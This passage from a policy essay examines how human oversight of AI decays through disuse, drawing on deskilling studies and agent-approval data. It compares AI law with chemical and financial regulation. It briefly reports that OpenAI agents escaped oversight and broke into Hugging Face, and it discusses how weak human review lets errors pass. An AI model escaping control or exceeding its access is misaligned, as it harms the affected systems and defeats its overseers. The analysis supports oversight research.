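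The two companies are closer on gradual harm than this contrast suggests. Google placed manipulation under misuse, so its category fits a propaganda campaign much better than a model that accidentally flatters its users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said problems with a model's personality could block a release, even though its catastrophic-risk framework does not cover them.

Either company can rewrite its framework. California requires a large developer to publish a justification for any material change, but the developer can still drop a category that falls outside the state's definition of catastrophe. The EU Code gives signatories less freedom. OpenAI signed it in 2025, so it must assess harmful manipulation for the European market even though version 2 of its own framework does not track that risk.

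## Erosion of human oversight

Human oversight is the practical ability of people to understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system does. A model can escape human oversight, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. People can also lose oversight gradually through disuse, even while keeping every formal power. For example, caseworkers may still have a "reject" button and the authority to decide, but nobody has pressed the button for months. Frontier laws deal mainly with escape, while Kulveit's theory of gradual disempowerment depends largely on disuse.

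### From reliable advice to dependence

Human oversight could fall into disuse when a system gives good advice, because checking it rarely turns up a mistake. Staff would reasonably check less, and would lose some skill as they worked through fewer cases unaided. New colleagues would never acquire that skill. Managers would notice that reviewers change almost nothing, and cut posts. By then, going back would mean hiring and training people for a job that few still know how to do, so the organisation would keep the system even if it had doubts about it.

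The psychology behind the early steps of this erosion predates modern AI. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at. It also cites Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms act as rubber stamps in practice.

The later steps have less support. The experiments on AI advice are too short to show how staff numbers change, so the prediction of job cuts rests on ordinary budget logic. An organisation could instead spend the time it saves on stricter checks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules in debt cases, although it would require more manual review. The researchers hope that an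 AI assistant would give courts the capacity for such changes. But they treat lock-in as an unsolved problem, because a court that relies on complex software may find it harder to change how it applies the law.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel, but only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The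 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, so the tool did not clearly make up for the decline.

The study was observational, and something else may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the two centres that had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after unusually good results. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the article does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen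 at random.

A newer trial suggests otherwise. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their initial rate once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients.

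Both results could be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would make dependence easier to reverse, but it would not help a hospital whose system fails suddenly while its doctors are used to having it. The Norwegian trial is also a weak test for experienced doctors, since people who gain nothing from a tool may not have relied on it much.

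*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Outside medicine, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced how much mathematical knowledge students retained, a decline that calculators and search engines had not caused. It attributes this to "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of handing over one narrow step. If the same happened in an organisation, recruits would never learn the work they are supposed to check.

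### Following advice and ignoring it

In experiments, people do not always follow AI advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles difficult questions about food assistance. Caseworkers without help answered 49% correctly, while those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time answered 76% correctly. But an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own.

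The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, even those with a chatbot that was always right scored only 65%. If accuracy on such questions were all that mattered, the agency would do better to use the chatbot alone. This is the main problem with treating less checking as a harm in itself. A reviewer is worth having only if they catch more errors than they introduce, or if people want someone to be answerable for the decision.

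Results from other studies vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected a mistake after good advice in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%, and that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's error when doing so took extra effort. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people admitted ignorance less often after seeing an AI's answer, although the researchers had chosen questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

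How a system presents its advice makes a large difference. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that linked each recommendation to the relevant passage in the court file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who did not. On most legal requirements, students and AI together did better than either alone, and the students caught most of the AI's mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two forms of AI help for people reporting illegal content online. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers was 28 percentage points higher with evaluative AI than with a conventional recommendation and explanation.

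Worledge's team also found that court staff working without AI barely reviewed cases. They had about four minutes for each one. The court rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests for judgment against people who had not responded to a debt claim, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. Human oversight can therefore be close to a formality before AI is introduced, and a good AI assistant may restore some of it.

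Reliance on a tool does not always grow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in which use tended to decline. But people could easily ignore both of these tools, and an AI agent that does the work itself is harder to ignore.

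### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The company infers that they had moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike autonomous agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

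Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and began a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users aren't reading them. To test this, the company had an outside vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

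Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. In August 2026 the company began making the automated check the default, so that users no longer approve each action. Human oversight in the ordinary sense has declined, but the user is probably safer. Users also seem to save their attention for choices that deserve it, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. However, they lose the habit of examining individual commands, which they would need if the automated check failed.

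### Escape, design and single decisions

SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but not staff who stop checking the model's advice. The act counts crimes and cyberattacks only if they happen with "no meaningful human oversight", so reflexive approval could help keep an incident outside the law meant to cover it. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 people approved a dangerous command. If such a command led to a disaster, the developer could argue that a human had supervised it, though a court might answer that approving a request without reading it is not meaningful oversight.

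The European Commission's Code of Practice defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An agency with no trained staff left has arguably lost that ability in practice. But nearly all the causes the Code lists, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, are features of models. The Code separately lists the "level of human oversight" as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer may therefore consider how closely customers supervise its model, but it need not ask them how often they overrule the model.

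Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to addressing the disuse of human oversight. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not yet apply because the EU has postponed them.

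Article 14 concerns what overseers can do. An agency could have a well-designed screen, trained staff and a clear power to overrule the AI, yet its staff could still overrule it less each year. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that such compliance can create a false sense of control, though he offers no data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes conditions that address behaviour more directly. For example, it proposes that training include cases the AI is known to get wrong, and that overruling the AI not count against an employee who has to meet a quota.

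Laws on automated decisions apply to individual cases. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means and gives people a right to human intervention. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply when a person nominally makes the decision but relies heavily on a score, though only after someone challenges it.

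In Colorado, someone who loses a job or a benefit may be able to have a human reconsider the decision. California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A business is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. When the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn it. Neither state's rules require a business to publish how often its reviewers disagree with the software.

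| Rule | What it examines | Who might notice reviewers overruling AI less often |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A model's conduct in one incident | Nobody |
| EU Code, loss of control | Whether people can still direct or stop a model | The developer, if customers share their records |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system's design | The maker or user, if either analyses the records |
| GDPR, Article 22 | One automated decision | A regulator or court, after a complaint |
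| Colorado's act | One adverse decision | The business, if it counts its own reviews |
| California's automated-decision rules | Human involvement in one decision | The business, if it counts its own reviews |

These laws do not cover some of the organisations where dependence on AI could matter most. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, so a federal agency's growing reliance on a model would not count as a catastrophic risk even if it ended in a disaster. Legislators could keep the same exemptions in a single merged statute, so the split does not cause them.

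### A benefits agency whose reviewers stop disagreeing

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. An AI system recommends a decision on each, and a human reviewer accepts or overturns it. Reviewers overturn 8% of recommendations in the first year and 0.5% in the fourth. The agency's managers might conclude that the system has improved, while a critic might conclude that the reviewers have stopped checking carefully.

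If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors, they overturn *e* × *d* of all recommendations, assuming they never overturn a correct one. Many combinations of *e* and *d* can produce an overturn rate of 0.5%, so that rate could mean that the AI is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss most of its errors. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | AI errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
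|---|---|---|---|
| Year one: AI wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers catch 80% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Year four, better AI: wrong in 0.625%, reviewers catch 80% | 625 | 500 | 125 |
| Year four, weaker review: wrong in 10%, reviewers catch 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Year four, some of each: wrong in 2%, reviewers catch 25% | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

In year four, 125 claimants receive a wrong decision if the AI has improved and 9,500 do if review has weakened, even though the overturn rate is the same in both cases. In the last row, fewer people are harmed even though review has become much worse. The agency would have good reason to be pleased with that result, but also to worry about what would happen if an update made the AI worse.

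A blind audit would show whether the AI had improved, review had weakened, or both. Experts would decide 1,000 of the accepted claims again without seeing the AI's recommendations. They would find about one error if only the AI had improved, about 95 if only review had weakened, and about 15 if both had happened. The experts would need to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers, because unaided decisions are often wrong too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites findings that 44% of American food assistance denials are incorrect and that 20 to 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system contain errors.

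The agency could also plant known errors, as Anthropic did. If it slipped 100 wrong recommendations on fictitious claims into the review queue, the reviewers would catch about 80, 5 or 25 of them. This would measure their alertness directly, even if the AI made very few real mistakes. Having staff decide some claims without AI each month would show whether they could still do the job and give them practice.

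Some clues to the cause would be easy to gather. If the overturn rate fell sharply on the day a new model arrived, the model is the more likely cause. Weaker review is more likely if the rate fell gradually between updates while reviewers spent less time on each claim. Appeals would help less, because people don't appeal when they receive a benefit they should not have, and many who lose one never challenge the decision.

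### Who has to collect the evidence

None of the AI laws discussed here expressly requires a blind audit, planted errors or even a yearly overturn rate. The AI Act does require some of the data these checks would use. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are on its high-risk list, so they must record events automatically. But the agency has to keep the records for only six months unless other law requires longer, and could lawfully delete the first year's records long before the fourth year. The system's maker must also monitor performance throughout the system's life and evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A regulator could reasonably read that duty as covering overturn rates, though the maker would need the agency to supply them.

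A much older kind of rule, which requires case reviews, does better. The US Department of Agriculture has detailed data on errors in food-assistance cases from reviews in every state, which Gosciak and colleagues used to write their questions. Such a review programme would probably detect a rise in missed errors from 2,000 to 9,500, whatever the cause. It would not show whether the model or the reviewers were responsible unless the auditors also recorded what the AI had recommended.

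Courts and inquiries also address some failures, usually late. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over automated government benefits. They include Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in a royal commission; Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, which cost the state $20 million; and the childcare-benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. General law can clearly respond to wrong decisions on a large scale, but a slow decline in checking is much harder to bring to court before it has harmed enough people for a lawyer to take the case.

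The split does not explain why a single agency has no duty to run blind audits. Legislators could add that duty to the rules on high-risk systems, or to ordinary benefits law, without changing frontier regulation. The split may matter more when 20 agencies rely on the same model. If an update introduced a subtle error, each agency might see only its own low overturn rate, while the developer would know what had changed but not that reviewers across the agencies had stopped checking the model's output. A joined regime could require the agencies to send their audit results to the developer and to the office that supervises the model. A national benefits ministry could pool the agencies' figures on its own, but it would need the developer's records of each update to trace the error to its source.

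## Chemical regulation: accidents, products and long-term exposure

Chemical regulators have long added up small harms from separate sources. A pregnant woman may absorb similar chemicals from food packaging, nail polish and the air at work. The total may be unsafe even if each source is safe by itself, yet American law regulates each source separately. Chemical law also separates sudden accidents from slow poisoning, much as AI law separates catastrophes from everyday harms. Its record helps show whether such divisions leave gaps and how well legislators have closed them.

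### Accidents and everyday exposure

In July 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Nobody died immediately, but almost 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982. The current version, from 2012, applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Operators must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and those with the largest stocks must also produce a safety report and emergency plans.

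REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data about its hazards. The EU can then restrict the substance or require companies to get permission to use it.

American law has a similar division. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress passed an emergency-planning law in 1986, and in 1990 it ordered federal agencies to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers more routine risks. TSCA directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to evaluate industrial and commercial chemicals for "unreasonable risks", from manufacture to disposal, and to regulate them if necessary (Yen and Bowers, *Title I of the Toxic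 Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2021).

The Seveso directive has its own rule for adding up smaller hazards. Suppose a site holds 60% of the threshold quantity of each of two toxic gases. Neither stock is large enough to count by itself, but the directive adds the two fractions and applies because the total, 1.2, is above 1. Counting them together makes sense because one fire could release both gases. SB 53 has no comparable rule for adding linked incidents. The directive also covers serious danger that is "delayed", so an accident counts even if its victims fall ill years later.

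A factory that leaks small amounts of chemicals every day may never have a major accident, but it usually needs a pollution permit, and the EU's REACH regulation may restrict the chemicals it uses. Regulating accidents separately from long-term exposure therefore leaves few obvious gaps.

### Results of the accident rules

The roughly 12,000 sites under the Seveso directive have about 30 major accidents a year. In the United States, sites under EPA's accident rule reported roughly 150 harmful accidents a year in the decade to 2013 and about 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. These figures suggest but don't prove that the rules work. The number of American sites also fell, companies report their own accidents, and nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without the rules.

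Specialised rules can still miss an obvious danger. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France, killing about 30 people, and the EU then extended the directive to more stocks of the chemical. In 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, killing 15. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list of chemicals covered by EPA's accident-prevention rule, and the agency did not add it when it revised the rule in 2017, 2019 and 2024. This gap comes from a choice about what one regime covers, so giving accident inspectors responsibility for cosmetics or toys would not have closed it.

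### One substance, several regulators

Dividing regulation by product causes more trouble. Congress excluded pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices and several other products from TSCA, largely because other laws already covered them. Different regulators can therefore be responsible for the same substance, depending on where people encounter it.

| Source of exposure | Main federal regulator |
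|---|---|
| Pesticides, including residues on food | EPA, under pesticide and food law |
| Food packaging, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Workplaces | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA); EPA has overlapping powers |
| Toys and household goods | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC); EPA has overlapping powers |
| Other industrial and commercial uses | EPA, under TSCA |

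Toxicologists use a hazard index to check whether exposures that are safe separately are also safe together. They divide each exposure, *E*, by its reference level, *R*, which is the amount they consider safe, and add the results:

HI = *E*₁/*R*₁ + *E*₂/*R*₂ + … + *E*ₙ/*R*ₙ

An index above 1 means the combined exposure exceeds the level considered safe. Suppose a woman absorbs a chemical from food packaging, a shower curtain, the air at work and a factory near her home, and each source gives her 40% of the reference level. Four regulators who each examined one source would each find an index of 0.4 and approve it, but the total is 1.6. Even if one regulator eliminated its source, the index would still be 1.2. To bring it down to 1 with equal cuts, each regulator would have to cut its source by three-eighths.

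Even with an index of 1.6, the woman may not become ill, because reference levels include a safety margin. If the margin is 30, as in EPA's recent work on phthalates, she absorbs about 5% of the dose on which toxicologists based the reference level.

### When adding is valid

Adding exposures together makes sense only under certain conditions. EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis* (2025) sets them out for phthalates, chemicals that make plastic flexible. Some phthalates lower testosterone in male rat fetuses, which can cause genital malformations and reduce fertility.

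Risks from different chemicals can be added together only when the chemicals cause the same kind of harm. EPA combined the risks from six phthalates but left out a seventh, DIDP, because it does not affect male development as the others do. DIDP can damage the liver, but a risk to the liver and a risk to fetal development do not add up to a larger risk of either.

Scientists must also be able to compare the chemicals' strength. EPA estimated the dose of each phthalate that reduces fetal testosterone by the same amount, using one of them, DBP, as the standard. DINP has a relative potency of 0.21, so it takes nearly five times as much DINP as DBP to produce the same effect. This conversion is reliable only if the ratio stays about the same at high and low doses.

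The exposures must also overlap in time. The body eliminates phthalates within hours or days, and the most sensitive period for male development is between about the eighth and fourteenth weeks of pregnancy, so two exposures can combine if they happen on the same day but not if they happen a year apart. Past exposure matters much more for PFAS, industrial chemicals that can stay in the body for years.

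### Phthalates in toys, food and nail polish

In 2008 Congress banned three phthalates from toys and child care articles at concentrations above 0.1%, and temporarily banned three more. It told CPSC to convene an expert panel and then decide which other phthalates to ban. According to CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2017), the panel had to consider total exposure, including exposure from personal care products, even though CPSC cannot regulate those products.

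The panel reported in July 2014 that 10% of pregnant women and 5% of infants had a hazard index above 1, according to CPSC's 2022 notice of the same title. Pregnant women get little of their phthalate exposure from toys. EPA cites CPSC's estimates that women got 84 to 88% of their DEHP, one of the most common phthalates, from food, and 59 to 94% of their DBP from nail polish. FDA regulates both sources. So CPSC could ban phthalates in toys, but it could do little for most of the pregnant women with an index above 1.

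The panel recognised this problem. *Final Report Issued by CPSC's Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel* (2014), a trade association's summary, notes that the panel asked the agencies responsible for food and other products to assess three phthalates with the aim of reducing the risk. RAPS reported that legislators then wrote to the FDA to ask what it planned to do and whether it had enough legal authority.

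Although responsibility for chemicals is divided among agencies, the law on food additives has required FDA since 1958 to consider the combined effect of chemically related substances in the diet. In 2016 campaigners petitioned FDA to ban 28 phthalates from food packaging. FDA refused in May 2022, saying the evidence did not justify treating them as one group. It did withdraw approval for 23 phthalates, but manufacturers had already stopped using them.

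CPSC's own rule also divided its commissioners, who voted 3 to 2 in October 2017 to ban five more phthalates from toys and child care articles, including DINP, which was already under a temporary ban. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* accused the majority of ignoring newer data. Exposure had fallen since 2005 and 2006, when health officials collected the panel's data on pregnant women. CPSC replied that some women of reproductive age still had an index above 1, and that the law required "a reasonable certainty of no harm". It saw the decline as a sign that this and similar rules were working.

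### Why it took so long

| Step | Due or begun | Finished | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's report | Due April 2012 | July 2014 | Slow work within one agency's process |
| CPSC's rule on toys | Due January 2015 | October 2017 | Slow work within one agency |
| Industry's legal challenge to that rule | December 2017 | December 2022 | Litigation, though the ban stayed in force |
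| FDA's decision on food packaging | Petition in 2016 | May 2022 | A scientific dispute and slow work within one agency |
| EPA's evaluation of five phthalates under TSCA | December 2019 | January 2026 | Missed deadlines within one agency |

Most of these delays had little to do with divided law. CPSC finished its rule only after campaigners sued it in December 2016 for missing its deadline, according to National Law Review. An appeals court partly upheld the industry's challenge in 2021, ruling that CPSC had not given people a proper chance to comment on its reasoning and had not considered the costs of banning DINP. CPSC corrected both problems without changing the rule.

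EPA had long had trouble getting information about chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2009) found that the agency knew too little about many of them to decide whether to control them, and GAO had already urged Congress to make companies provide more of the evidence. Congress strengthened TSCA in 2016, but EPA then missed most of its new deadlines, which GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) attributes partly to poor workforce planning. A smaller problem is that EPA protects confidential business information by reporting national production of each phthalate only as a range, so wide that the agency could not tell whether production was rising or falling.

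The division by product explains why the panel's finding about total exposure led first to a ban on phthalates in toys, and why no agency could limit total exposure and then choose the cheapest way to meet that limit. But FDA controlled the two largest sources and declined to do more. Legislators could have ordered it to act without merging it with CPSC or EPA, so most of the phthalates record does not meet the test for a gap caused by the split. The example of the woman with four equal sources comes much closer to meeting it, because no single regulator could have solved her problem.

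### EPA adds up phthalates

EPA acknowledged in 2023 that it had until then evaluated chemicals under TSCA one at a time. Its scientific advisers warned against simply adding its estimates for each phthalate. Some estimates were deliberately high, for quick screening, while others described the likely range of exposure, so their sum would have had no clear meaning. Even within one agency, it may not be meaningful to add estimates made for different purposes.

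EPA used urine tests from a national health survey instead. These measure how much of a chemical someone has absorbed from all sources, including those outside TSCA, but cannot identify which source it came from. The table gives the 95th percentile of exposure to each phthalate among women aged 16 to 49 in 2017 and 2018, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Phthalate | Intake | Relative potency | Intake converted to DBP |
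|---|---|---|---|
| DBP | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| DEHP | 1.48 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| BBP | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| DIBP | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| DINP | 5.60 | 0.21 | 1.18 |
| Total | | | 3.55 |

DINP makes up almost two-thirds of the intake by weight but only a third of the total after the conversion. EPA compares the total with a level of 70, which it calls a full "risk cup". These women's exposure fills 5.1% of the cup, and the exposure of boys aged three to five fills 15.5%. The method probably overstates both figures, since few people are near the top of the range for all five phthalates at once.

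These results are much more reassuring than the panel's. Exposure to DEHP, DBP and BBP had fallen, but the panel and EPA also used different reference levels, so their figures are not directly comparable. The survey does not test children under three, and it includes too few people to represent workers who handle phthalates. Between 1999 and 2018, exposure to DIBP rose while exposure to DBP, a similar phthalate, fell. Manufacturers may have replaced DBP with DIBP, in which case a regulator that looked only at DBP would have overestimated the improvement.

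EPA then added this background exposure to its estimates for particular uses, such as a job in a plastics factory. The background makes up 6.2 to 15.5% of the exposure level that would raise concern, depending on the group. For a group at the top of that range, adding the background changes the result only if exposure from the job alone is between 84.5% and 100% of that level. Below 84.5%, the total stays under the level of concern, and above 100%, the job is a concern even without the background.

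In January 2026 EPA announced that five phthalates pose an unreasonable risk under certain conditions of use, so it must now write rules (National Law Review, *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates*, 2026). EPA found no unreasonable risk to consumers from the products it evaluated, but the evaluations left out food, packaging, medical devices and cosmetics. Its calculation of combined exposure did not give it power over those sources either. If a worker is also exposed through food, EPA can offset that exposure only by tightening workplace rules.

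### Pesticides under a single agency

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 went further by requiring EPA to consider aggregate exposure before it allows a pesticide residue on food. This is a person's combined exposure to the pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home. EPA must also consider the cumulative effect of other pesticides that cause harm in the same way. It must add a tenfold safety factor unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe for children.

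EPA regulates both household and agricultural pesticides, so it could choose which uses to cut. In 2000, manufacturers agreed with EPA to end nearly all household uses of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that children could encounter both at home and in food. The act also gave EPA ten years to review 9,721 existing limits on pesticide residues. By August 2006, EPA had reviewed nearly all of them and recommended revoking about 3,200 and changing about 1,200.

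This is the best evidence that a joined assessment can change what people are exposed to, but it does not show how much of the change came from adding exposures together. The deadline and the extra safety factor would have led to some of the same decisions, and some of the limits EPA revoked were for uses that companies had already abandoned. The act leaves out exposure at work, so a farm worker's total exposure is undercounted. The act also did not prevent later delays. Campaigners asked EPA in 2007 to end the remaining food uses of chlorpyrifos, EPA did so in 2021, and a court overturned the decision in 2023.

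### Referrals between agencies

TSCA also has a procedure, in section 9, for risks that another agency could handle. EPA's *TSCA Section 9 Relationship to Other Federal Laws* explains that EPA can send the other agency a report and ask it to decide whether it could reduce the risk sufficiently. The agency then has to say whether the risk exists. EPA has wide discretion over whether to make such a referral. According to the text that J. J. Keller reproduces, once EPA has made one, it may not use its main TSCA powers if the other agency finds no such risk or begins its own action in time.

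EPA has rarely used the formal procedure, and the results have been slow. In 1985 it referred two chemicals to OSHA: methylenedianiline, used in making plastics, and butadiene, used in making rubber. OSHA issued standards for them in 1992 and 1996. In 1986 EPA also referred glycol ethers, a group of solvents. OSHA proposed a standard in 1993 and withdrew it ten years later, after companies had largely stopped using the solvents. The delay came partly from the referral, because a second agency had to build its own case, and partly from the demanding process OSHA must follow for any new standard.

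An agency may also assume, without formally asking, that another has dealt with a risk. According to EHS Daily Advisor's report on a House hearing, EPA left workers out of its evaluations of two chemicals, including the solvent methylene chloride, apparently because it expected OSHA to protect them. A former director of health standards at OSHA told the hearing that OSHA had much weaker powers. The campaign group EDF has criticised similar reasoning about new chemicals. This resembles the problem Buzbee described, in which each regulator can leave the work to another.

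OSHA and EPA turned out to have very different powers. OSHA has limited methylene chloride in workplace air to 25 parts per million since 1997. When EPA regulated the solvent under TSCA in 2024, it banned most uses and set a limit of 2 parts per million for most remaining uses. Workers benefited from the overlap between the two agencies' powers, but only after EPA stopped assuming that OSHA's rules were enough.

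### One substance, one assessment

The EU has also begun to treat related chemicals together. Since July 2020, REACH has banned four phthalates from many consumer products if they make up 0.1% or more of the plasticised material, "individually or in any combination". A manufacturer therefore cannot comply by keeping each phthalate below 0.1% if their total reaches that limit. But the restriction exempts materials that touch food, which fall under separate rules.

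A broader reform, called "one substance, one assessment", took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) creates a common database, run by ECHA, and a system for monitoring chemical risks. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Establishing a common data platform on chemicals in Europe* (2026) says the database will link data from five EU agencies, including those for food, medicines and workplace safety. It will cover emissions, human exposure and the reference levels each agency uses, according to EU-OSHA's *New EU rules to streamline chemical assessments*. A second regulation reassigns scientific work among the agencies. Expression Cosmétique reports that a directive transferring more tasks to ECHA will apply from August 2027.

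A shared database should make it harder for two agencies to use different safe levels for the same substance without noticing. It could also give toxicologists the exposure figures they need to calculate a hazard index. But the reform mostly leaves decisions about food, toys and workplaces under separate laws, so officials could agree that total exposure was too high and still disagree about who should reduce it. ECHA is still building the database, and it is too early to tell whether the reform will lead to faster decisions.

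### AI harms have no common dose

EPA could add up exposures to different phthalates because the chemicals have measurable doses, a shared effect and known relative strengths. The different forms of manipulation have none of these. Researchers measure political persuasion in points on an opinion scale, exploitative design in extra minutes of use, and flattery by its effect on how people judge their own quarrels. Nobody has shown how many points on the opinion scale are equivalent to an hour of unwanted chatting, or that the two contribute to the same harm.

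A reference level for persuasion would be even harder to set. People don't need phthalates, but they do benefit from hearing good arguments, such as when a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor. A safe level of persuasion would depend on whether the claims were true, who was making them and whether the listener could respond.

Lost oversight has a similar problem, since the rate at which reviewers overrule an AI system is ambiguous even for a single agency. No test can measure the total loss of oversight across all the systems reviewers rely on, as a urine sample can measure a person's total exposure to a chemical. Blind audits and planted errors come closest, but each result applies to one task and one version of the software. A developer may also replace a model within months, whereas the potency of DEHP does not change.

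*Cumulative Risk Evaluation of Phthalates Under TSCA* proposes grouping chemicals with non-chemical stressors that contribute to the same health problem. That approach would suit AI better because it starts from the harm and allows different kinds of causes. The harm must still be measurable, as injuries and financial losses are. An official could add up the $10 losses from several companies' assistants without first deciding what counts as a dose of manipulation.

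## Financial regulation: consumer protection and the stability of banks

Financial regulators can add up harms more easily than officials trying to measure manipulation by AI, because losses on mortgages, securities and bank shares are all measured in money. American regulators had this advantage in the 2000s and still allowed millions of unaffordable home loans to grow into a banking crisis.

Prudential regulation is supposed to keep financial firms and the financial system solvent. Its supervisors check that a bank has enough capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) and enough cash to pay people who want their deposits back. Conduct regulation covers how firms treat customers, such as whether they hide fees or sell products the buyer cannot use.

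Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year from an insurance policy on which few buyers could ever claim. A prudential supervisor may see a healthy source of income, while a conduct supervisor sees a product that cheats people. If a court later makes the bank repay ten years of sales, the $1 billion bill becomes a problem for the prudential supervisor too.

### From one bad loan to a banking crisis

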